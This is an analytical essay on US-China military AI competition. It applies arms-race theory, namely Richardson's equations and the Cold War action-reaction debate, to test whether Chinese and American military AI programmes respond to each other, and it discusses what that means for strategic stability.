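# Action and reaction in US-China military AI competition, and its effect on strategic stability

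## Military AI in China and the United States, and what strategic stability means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for sensing, analysis, targeting, command, cyber operations, logistics or the control of uncrewed vehicles. The United States and China are both adding it to their forces, and officials and analysts in each country describe this as a contest with rivals. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, the contest matters beyond conventional war. If AI helps one military see further or act faster, its rival may become less confident of surviving an attack, which would give the rival's government reasons to build more weapons or to use its existing ones sooner. Strategic stability is the condition in which governments have only weak reasons to do either.

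### What military AI does

A navy that hunts submarines collects far more underwater sound than its analysts can listen to. In a Hoover Institution essay written around 2019, Elsa Kania described how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, was supporting research that applied machine learning to such recordings. The interest has continued since then. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations to companies to bid for work) from 2023 and 2024, and found many for ways to detect American naval forces on and under the sea.

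Sensing of this kind feeds decision-support systems, which fuse information and recommend assessments, targets or courses of action to a commander. One well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places that are off limits. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart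 System* (2026). Stanley is responsible for the system, and his figure measures speed, not how many of the 13,000 were the right targets.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Stokes described China's FH-97A as an autonomous uncrewed aircraft, then in development, that would fly in a team with a crewed one. Stokes also warned against inferring much about a vehicle's autonomy from its lack of a crew. Uncrewed vehicles range from remote-controlled machines with essentially no autonomy to ones that can navigate, pick targets and fire on their own, and the two may look much the same from outside.

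Most military AI, unlike an aircraft, has no shape that a satellite can photograph. It goes into equipment that a force already owns, such as better sonar software for a submarine or maintenance forecasts that keep more aircraft ready to fly. Kania, in the Hoover Institution essay, expected many early uses to be improvements of this sort, with few outward signs, and Stokes observed that satellite imagery is a poor tool for tracking software. A rival can count missile silos, but it has to judge algorithms from speeches, procurement notices and parades, and can overestimate or underestimate them.

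### China's three stages and its theory of how to win

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives a force modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization, the newest stage, builds AI and related technologies into the whole force. Kania found that Chinese writers also use this term to cover new theories of operations, new training and the infrastructure to support both.

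In 2020, as Stokes recounted, China's leaders set the goal of advancing all three stages together by 2027, instead of finishing one before starting the next. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes a similar parallel approach today. The PLA still has much to do. According to Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in July 2026 that the PLA should “gradually build an intelligent military system”. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that many PLA decision-makers are coming to expect major obstacles, and warned that AI might open new weaknesses for an adversary to exploit.

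The PLA's theory of how to win largely determines what it wants AI to do. An American force in the western Pacific would fight as a network. Its ships would rely on aircraft or satellites to find targets, data links to carry orders, and supply ships to bring ammunition. Under its concept of system destruction warfare, the PLA would paralyse such a force by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, without having to sink it ship by ship. A companion concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for AI to help find the weak points. These shift constantly in a real battle, and Stokes argued that only computers could process the information fast enough to find and hit them.

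The PLA's purchasing fits this doctrine. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for tools to counteract American space systems, for software that matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. They also found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. These requests don't establish that the PLA has acquired the capabilities. Most of the projects had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests also don't include the PLA's classified purchases.

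### American programmes in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an “AI-first” force. His strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, “from campaign planning to kill chain execution”. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He described a race that would last for the foreseeable future and wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger than “imperfect alignment”, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

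The Pentagon had about 1.5 million AI users in May, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael (Smith, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, 2026). Much of this use is presumably office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August. Maven is closer to combat, and Harper reported that its users doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The office in charge of Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term “artificial intelligence”, not because it reached a technical milestone (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization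 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

The largest sums are for uncrewed systems. Under its Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mainly cheap ones built for one-way attacks. It plans to buy about 60,000 of them from the winners of its second competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

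The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees the development of such systems, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the new request combines spending on uncrewed systems from across the department, and the 2026 budget already included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to Tom's Hardware. Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

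Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. Planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), but Congress would have to authorize a new command of this rank.

### The three American offsets

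American strategists have treated autonomy and AI as the latest in a line of offsets. An offset is a capability or strategy meant to cancel a rival's advantage without matching it. The first American offset was nuclear weapons, which let the United States face larger Soviet armies without raising equally large ones. The second combined stealth, precision strike and the battle networks that connect sensors to weapons. The Pentagon began the Third Offset in the mid-2010s out of concern that China and Russia were catching up. It focused on learning systems, teams of humans and machines, and autonomous weapons. Today's programmes have other names but involve much the same technologies.

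System destruction warfare is also an offset by this definition. It targets the battle networks of the second American offset, and it could succeed without China matching the United States ship for ship.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up arms quickly. Its two parts are crisis stability, in which neither side feels pressure to attack first once a confrontation has begun, and arms-race stability, in which neither side feels pressure to expand or improve its forces because its rival might gain an advantage.

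A single decision can help one part of strategic stability and harm the other. Suppose a state keeps 20 nuclear missiles in silos at locations its rival knows, and the rival could destroy 18 of them and shoot down the remaining two. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to attack, and the state, knowing this, has a reason to launch before it loses everything. Now the state adds 80 missiles on trucks. If the rival can find only half the trucks, 42 missiles survive even its best attack, far more than its defences can stop. Crisis stability improves because the rival no longer gains by attacking first. But the rival now faces an arsenal five times as large and cannot be sure it is meant only for retaliation, so it orders more missiles and interceptors of its own, which starts an arms race.

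In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin, a Chinese specialist in nuclear arms control, argues that the growth of China's arsenal supports stability because it secures China's ability to retaliate. He writes that some American experts, accustomed to nuclear superiority, find the same growth alarming.

"Strategic stability" has no agreed meaning. Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene avoided the term in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) because it had too many competing definitions, and wrote of "strategic risks" instead. Li distinguishes two schools among Chinese experts. The holistic school, which Li associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, takes strategic stability to mean comprehensive stability among nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is widely influential among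 diplomats and scholars of international relations, and Li suggests that it may explain why nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often cover more general topics. The reductionist school, to which Li belongs, consists of technical experts and some military scholars. They use the term as the original theory did, to mean a situation in which states have little incentive to launch nuclear attacks or engage in arms races.

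The reductionists and their American counterparts disagree less about the definition of strategic stability than about whether Washington should accept the condition it describes. According to Li, stability requires the United States to accept that China could retaliate after an American first strike. Some Americans regard this as unavoidable. Others want to limit the damage China could do, through missile defence and better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, and they fear that a China secure in its nuclear deterrent would use conventional force more freely. Chinese scholars therefore see American policy as contradictory, because Washington asks for talks on strategic stability while building the means to escape it.

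The Pentagon describes its aims differently. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) proposes wider military contacts with a focus on strategic stability, while listing "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, in nuclear and other domains, among the PLA's goals for 2027. Li is a party to this argument, and Li's case depends on China's new weapons being only for retaliation, which American planners are unlikely to take on trust.

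Chinese analysts already apply both parts of the definition to AI. According to Yuan, Beijing expects American military AI to undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race. Whether that expectation is sound depends on whether each side's programme responds to the other's or both sides have their own reasons, such as the PLA's doubts about its officers. It also depends on whether each side sees the other accurately when so much of the capability is software, and whether any of this gives either government a stronger incentive to strike first.

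## What an action-reaction process is and how to test for one

An action-reaction process is a competition in which one side's military programme causes a change in the other's, which in turn causes a further change in the first. Both causal links have to hold. If China built drone swarms because the United States did, but the United States would have built the same swarms without China, the competition would not be an action-reaction process, because only China would be reacting.

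### Richardson's equations

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, wrote afterwards that arms on one side made arms on the other side unavoidable. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the war, put much the same thought into mathematics in 1919. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the model as a pair of equations. Call the two countries A and B, and their levels of arms x and y:

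dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. The reaction term, ky, makes A build faster the more arms B has. The fatigue term, ax, slows A's buildup as the burden of its own arms rises. The constant, g, represents A's motives for arming that are unrelated to B's arms; Richardson thought of it as grievance. The second equation describes B's arms in the same way.

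Suppose both countries start with no arms and have a fatigue of 1 and a constant of 1. If each has a reaction of 0.5, both settle at a level of 2. At that level, the rival's arms add 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the rate of building, the constant adds another 1, and fatigue subtracts 2, so the level stops changing. If each has a reaction of 0, and so ignores the other, both still arm up to a level of 1. If each has a reaction of 1.2, the rival's arms add more to the rate of building than fatigue subtracts, so both keep arming without limit.

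| Reaction | Level after 1 period | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 2.46 | 8.59 | 31.95 | none |

In the top row, both countries' arms rise from nothing at the same time and pace, although neither country takes the other into account. Parallel growth alone therefore doesn't prove that the countries are reacting to each other.

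Runaway growth doesn't prove an action-reaction process either. We can set the reaction to 0 again, but replace fatigue with an arms industry that grows with every order and lobbies for the next one, so that each unit of arms a country owns adds 0.2 to its rate of building. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.2x + 1, which produces exactly the numbers in the bottom row. Statisticians call this an identification problem because two different causes lead to the same data. Smith adds a third possibility, that both countries are responding to some other country.

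Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. He took the exponential growth in spending as support for the model, but the identification problem makes this weak evidence. Later researchers tried to estimate the reaction terms directly, but Smith finds limited evidence in their work of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like the best case for a time. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted the model fairly well, but the relationship seems to have stopped holding at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers also have so much freedom in choosing what to measure, and over what period, that they can keep searching until the result agrees with what they already believed.

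Military AI is even harder to measure because nobody has a unit for counting it. Governments also respond to the arms they think a rival has, so overestimating those arms works like a larger reaction term.

The equations still help distinguish the possibilities. If A has a reaction of 0.5 and B has none, B settles at 1 and A at 1.5. Here B is the leader and A the follower. Richardson said the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not regard any of these outcomes as inevitable.

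### The Cold War dispute

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the phrase "action-reaction" famous in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He argued that the United States needed forces that could destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack, and that American planners had to size those forces against the "worst plausible case". If Soviet planners did the same, each side's margin of safety would become part of the other's worst case. McNamara concluded that a nuclear build-up by either country, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

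In the same speech, McNamara gave another cause of arms build-ups, one that can operate without a rival. He said nuclear weaponry had a "mad momentum", because once a weapon worked well, there was pressure from many directions to buy more of it than prudence required. He also endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China, even as he warned about the effects of such programmes.

George Rathjens, an MIT scholar who had served on defence science panels, developed the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1969 article in Scientific American. He warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. In the lines that Krepon quotes, he proposed reducing each side's uncertainty about what the other had and intended, because that uncertainty led planners to build for the worst case.

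Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who made his name at the RAND Corporation, thought that the American record refuted all this. He argued that a race requires at least a rising trend. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) showed that American spending on strategic forces, in constant 1974 dollars, had fallen from over $19 billion in its peak years to $6.77 billion in 1974. From 1961 it fell by an average of about 8 percent a year. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had also fallen, to two-fifths of its peak by 1972.

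The companion article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), disputed the claim that Americans habitually overestimated the Soviet threat and then overbuilt to meet it. Wohlstetter checked 51 long-range predictions that American defence secretaries had made about Soviet missile and bomber deployments. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two.

Wohlstetter also attacked the theory's logic, arguing that a large threat can discourage a response as easily as provoke one. McNamara refused to build a thick missile defence of American cities mainly because Soviet missiles were growing numerous enough to make it futile. In the 1950s, by contrast, American planners underestimated future Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs, and partly for that reason spent heavily on air defences that might have looked pointless had their forecasts been more accurate. If all of these outcomes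 count as "reactions", then whatever a government does will confirm the theory, which becomes what Wohlstetter called a "portentous tautology".

This last point seems the strongest to readers who care about method, and it is why a test has to specify in advance what would count against a claim. The budget figures are weaker evidence, because total spending can fall while individual programmes still respond to the other side. American strategic spending fell largely because the Air Force retired old equipment, including nearly 1,500 medium bombers of the B-47 family, and because air defences shrank to less than a seventh of their 1959 size. Krepon thinks that individual programmes did respond to the other side in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when missile defences and missiles with several independently aimed warheads were maturing together.

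The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) extended Wohlstetter's case and found episodes in which the United States acted and the Soviets did not respond, and others in which the Soviets built while the Americans did not. It concluded that the United States had never been the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race. That conclusion does not settle whether the two sides reacted to each other, and the institute grants that there were interactions. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, remarked that the Soviets built up when the Americans built up and also when the Americans slowed down. In Richardson's model, this pattern corresponds to a large constant term and a small reaction term for the Soviet Union.

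### Other explanations for parallel growth

Domestic politics and industry can produce arms without any help from a rival. Wohlstetter quoted Congressman Les Aspin, who said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy and never with the Soviet Union. A current version of this explanation would give more weight to companies. Katja Bego's 2026 Chatham House research paper on defence investment and the AI race describes a boom in military and dual-use technology and the rise of "patriotic tech", which blurs the line between civilian and military business. A company that has raised money to build military AI needs a military to buy it, so it has an interest in portraying the rival as close behind. If domestic pressure is the main cause of arms purchases, they should follow elections, budget fights and the products that companies have ready, and they should continue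 even when the rival slows down. But as Wohlstetter cautioned, bureaucracies also contain people whose job is to cut spending, and the advocates of a new weapon are not guaranteed to win.

Technological momentum, a more general form of McNamara's "mad momentum", means that militaries adopt a technology because it has become available and works. In *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, Shkurti Özdemir (2024) used three models from the scholar Barry Buzan to compare this explanation with action-reaction and domestic structure in the American and Chinese cases, and found that external threats and internal motives both mattered but that technology was the main driver. This view has some merit, because armed forces did not create most of the AI they now want. Michael Horowitz, writing for CNAS (2018), cited an estimate that private investors in North America put $15 billion to $23 billion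 into AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. But the technology's availability can explain why many militaries took up AI at about the same time, not why one of them chose a particular use, such as anti-submarine warfare. The same image-recognition software can look for warships in satellite photographs or for cracks in an aircraft's wing.

Militaries also learn from wars in which the rival took no part. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that American forces had been slow to absorb the lessons of modern battlefields. It also noted that American operations in 2026 had exposed low stocks of munitions. A general who watches cheap drones destroy expensive vehicles has a reason to buy drones even if China has none. Purchases made for this reason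 should resemble whatever worked in the war, and the surge in orders should follow the fighting.

Emulation is copying a leading military because it leads. Officers elsewhere may study the most successful armed forces as models of a modern force, and adopt their equipment, organization and vocabulary. Emulation is hard to distinguish from reaction when the leader is also the rival. It is the more likely explanation if the copied features don't help against the leader, and if countries on good terms with the leader copy them too. A country that feared the leader would often do better with an offset, which may not resemble the capability it counters.

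These explanations can all be partly true of one programme. In Richardson's model, with a reaction of 0.5, half of each country's final level of arms comes from the constant and would exist even if the rival had no arms. An official who says "we would be doing this anyway" and another who says "they forced us to" might both be right about that country.

### Four tests for a claimed reaction

The first test is timing. The supposed response has to come after the other side's step, or at least after the responding government expected that step, with enough time in between for someone to have made a decision. The plausible gap depends on the weapon. In the period Wohlstetter studied, the Soviets took roughly a year and a half to build a land-based missile launcher and about two and a half years to build one on a submarine. Software can change much faster, so a gap that would be normal for a submarine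 should raise doubts that a software change was a response. Timing is better at ruling claims out than at establishing them. A programme that began before the rival's cannot have started as a response to it, although the rival may have caused it to grow.

A programme should also fit the threat that supposedly caused it. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that he wanted autonomous systems to hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. The interceptors fit a particular Chinese weapon, but the mine hunters fit a problem that Iran poses, so they would be poor evidence of a reaction to China even if both appeared under the same budget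 heading.

Statements by decision-makers are also evidence, especially those they made to each other. A public speech about the enemy is weak evidence because it may help to win money or votes. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes this complaint about the phrase "arms race" itself, which it says speakers usually use to press for spending, criticize incumbents or demand measures against some risk. Krepon quotes a private conversation in December 1962 in which McNamara told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it, and buy that. This is good evidence that worst-case planning happened in the Pentagon, but much weaker evidence of a response to any particular Soviet weapon, because McNamara was insuring against uncertainty in general.

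The hardest test is whether a military would have done the same thing if its rival had not acted. This can't be observed directly, but analysts can look at the plans the military had beforehand, what countries outside the rivalry bought, or what happened when the threat went away. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and a main justification was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that severely restricted those defences, but the United States kept deploying the missiles. The programme passes the tests of timing and fit, and its official justification also supports treating it as a reaction to Soviet defences. However, its continuation after the treaty suggests that by then other motives, such as the wish to hit more targets with each missile, were enough to sustain it.

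A claim that passes only the first two tests is no more than plausible. Private evidence makes it much stronger, and comparing the programme with what would have happened anyway indicates how much of it is due to the rival. To show a full action-reaction process, the evidence has to support the claim in both directions, because Beijing may respond to Washington without Washington then responding to Beijing.

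### Is it an "arms race"?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He starts from the point that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. His main argument is about spending, and it uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace defines an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic forces. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25.

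Spending on military AI was far below this level. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre repeated the argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, putting AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use the technology well.

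The figures have since risen sharply. The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, of which $46 billion was for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". That is about 4 percent of the whole request, although the category is broader than Bloomberg's, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* reports that the whole request was $1.5 trillion, an increase of 44 percent. On its face, this is far beyond Wallace's threshold.

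But $350 billion of the total depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Without that money, the total would be $1.15 trillion, about 9 percent more than the previous year's before inflation, which is just short of an arms race by Wallace's measure. Funding for autonomy is especially uncertain. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in the part that depends on reconciliation, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports only $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the base budget.

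Congress could still fund some of this. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into regular funding, according to their summary *Defense, 2027*. Michael has said that the Pentagon may favour cheaper autonomous weapons over its most sophisticated platforms if the reconciliation money doesn't arrive, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. In that case, spending on autonomy could take a larger share of a smaller budget.

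Even the full increase would not by itself meet Wallace's definition, which also requires the rival's spending to jump and the rivalry to be the cause. The Senate committee attributed its spending to threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. Outsiders cannot calculate how fast China's spending on military AI is growing because of classified purchases.

Using money as the test has a deeper problem. Scharre calls the US-Soviet nuclear competition a classic arms race, but by Wohlstetter's figures American strategic budgets fell for 13 years in the middle of it. Either that period was not a race, as Wohlstetter believed, or a race can go on without abnormal spending. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* allowed for the second possibility in the 1950s by distinguishing quantitative races, in which countries build up more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they replace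 existing weapons with new kinds. Military AI fits the qualitative description much better, and an important software upgrade may add little to a budget.

Scharre accepts part of this reply. In the 2021 article, Scharre warned of an "arms race in speed", in which each military automates more of its decisions because the other's are getting faster, until both have lost control over the pace of fighting and neither has gained an advantage. Scharre took the model from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other, and preferred the term "security dilemma" for the wider competition. A contest in speed would be an action-reaction process by definition, regardless of how much either military spent.

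Other critics object to the word "race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition has no finish line and that knowledge of AI leaks so readily that a country that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. The finish-line argument is weak, since no arms race has had one. The leakage is more interesting because it is a second way one side's progress can cause the other's. A Chinese laboratory that copies an American model advances because of American work, but it is taking an opportunity and might not feel threatened at all.

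Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race may create one, because each government would treat the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They quote Hegseth's statement that military AI "is going to be a race". If US officials act on that belief, their programmes may be real reactions even if the Chinese programme they have in mind is small, late or nonexistent.

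## Does American advantage drive Chinese military AI?

Kania argued in the Hoover Institution essay that the PLA's reaction to the Third Offset shaped its priorities under Xi Jinping. The reasoning behind claims like this has three premises:

1. Chinese strategists believed that China was behind in military AI.
2. They traced the gap to American programmes.
3. The PLA then chose AI projects that would close the gap or cancel its effect.

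Chinese anxiety about falling behind is the easiest premise to document, but the other premises need separate evidence. A military that feels backward may still buy AI for internal reasons, such as inexperienced officers or a general order to modernize.

### What Chinese strategists wrote

The fullest evidence about Chinese beliefs comes from Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). Zeng searched China's largest academic database for every article with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. The search returned 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. Most of the authors worked for military institutes, universities or companies. Zeng reviewed each article and used text-analysis software to count words and the phrases around them.

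The earliest article, from 1988, is about software to support commanders' decisions. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, noted how quickly such software was developing in the United States and urged China to study it with "some sense of urgency". Few others wrote about the subject until 2015 and 2016, when the number of articles began to rise rapidly.

Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, and references to it outnumber those to all other countries combined. Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released the Third Offset to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Two other authors thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. Among the few dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder",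 but they did not claim that China was ahead. Zeng concluded that Chinese strategists treat the United States as both the rival they measure themselves against and a model to copy, and that they write more about catching up than overtaking.

This is good evidence that Chinese strategists believed they were behind. A later section considers whether they were right. Some of them had an interest in saying so, since the need to catch up can help justify a bigger budget, and Wang's employer makes military electronics. Zeng also acknowledges that public journals are not planning documents. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, described Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution as "largely abstract and speculative", according to Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation*.

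The figure of 90 articles is hard to interpret because Zeng chose the sample by title words. An engineer writing about recognizing submarines in sonar recordings has little reason to put "military" in the title, so the search probably misses much of the technical work closest to real equipment. It does catch general surveys, such as one article comparing American and Russian uses of military AI and another on the "world's military powers", neither of which could avoid mentioning the United States. Zeng also does not compare the figure with other subjects. If Chinese articles on military logistics mention the United States just as often, the 90 articles reflect a general habit of Chinese military scholarship rather than a particular concern about AI.

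Searching by title words also affects the measured trend. In October 2017, Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentization", a phrase that contains both of Zeng's search terms in Chinese. After that, authors had a reason to use the phrase in their titles whatever they thought of the United States. This can't explain the surge of 2015 and 2016, but it may explain some of the later growth.

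### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

Zeng links the surge to two events. In November 2014, the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the initiative that became known as the Third Offset. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It also defeated China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017.

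Chinese experts disagreed about the Third Offset. *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017) reported that hundreds of Chinese papers had discussed it since 2014. Some called it a trap to drag China and Russia into an arms race, others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses, and a third group thought it was a serious attempt to preserve American technological superiority. Fan, a retired PLA senior colonel, took it seriously but saw it as a sign of American anxiety about relative decline. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) described an article by two Chinese air force professors who expected the United States to struggle to keep any edge because technology spreads easily.

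These disagreements would lead to different policies. A PLA planner who thinks the Third Offset is a trap should refuse to compete, and one who thinks it is a hoax can ignore it. Only a planner who thinks it is serious has a reason to hurry, so the large number of Chinese papers doesn't by itself show that China reacted strongly.

AlphaGo seems to have impressed the PLA more directly. The most cited and most downloaded article in Zeng's sample explains how the program worked and what it might do for armed forces. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that AlphaGo and Deep Green, an American military project to simulate how battles might unfold, had been inspirations. Hu thought that China could catch up gradually in mechanization and informatization, but that with intelligentization, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a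 war might come first. In August 2016, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called for AI in its joint command system. According to Kania's essay, the department cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's potential.

But AlphaGo was a civilian program in which the Pentagon had no part. A PLA officer who watched the match and began to think about command software was responding to a technology that had been shown to work, and would have had much the same reason to do so if a laboratory in a neutral country had built it. That response is technological momentum, whereas an action-reaction process has to start with a rival's military programme. Annual counts of articles can't separate the two causes, because only 16 months passed between Hagel's announcement and Lee's defeat.

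One could reply that AlphaGo alarmed the PLA because an American company owned it and the American military might use the same methods. Hu mentioned AlphaGo and Deep Green together, which suggests that Chinese strategists did not sharply distinguish American companies from the American military. I find this reply somewhat persuasive, but it changes the claim.

 On this version, the cause is American technology in general, and restraint by the Pentagon would have done little to reassure Beijing.

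### The 2017 AI development plan

In July 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), called for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and for its core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council also wanted AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment. It acknowledged that China lagged behind "developed countries" in areas such as core algorithms and high-end chips.

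Zeng argues that Beijing was emulating two AI reports that the White House published in 2016. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the Go defeats also played a role, Quartz reported. Both explanations fit the timing, but some of the plan's origins are earlier. In May 2016, before the White House reports, Chinese ministries issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* to carry out a 2015 State Council policy and find new sources of economic growth, according to CSET's translation. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018).

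The technical priorities also have a Chinese source. The 2017 plan emphasizes big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence, and autonomous systems. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe had listed essentially the same five in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), and he based his recommendations on China's social needs and information environment.

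In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Rogier Creemers described military modernization as only one of the plan's goals, which also included containing healthcare costs for an ageing population. In the same collection, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that bureaucratic interests also shaped the plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and it tied AI to nearly every other major science programme. The plan is therefore weak evidence of a military reaction to the United States. Its resemblance to the American reports may well be emulation, since Japan and the European Union were also writing AI strategies.

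### What the PLA asked companies to build

Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA chose to do. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and a language model to find about 9,000 AI-related requests in a larger collection of PLA procurement documents, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the original Chinese, and focused on uses such as command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

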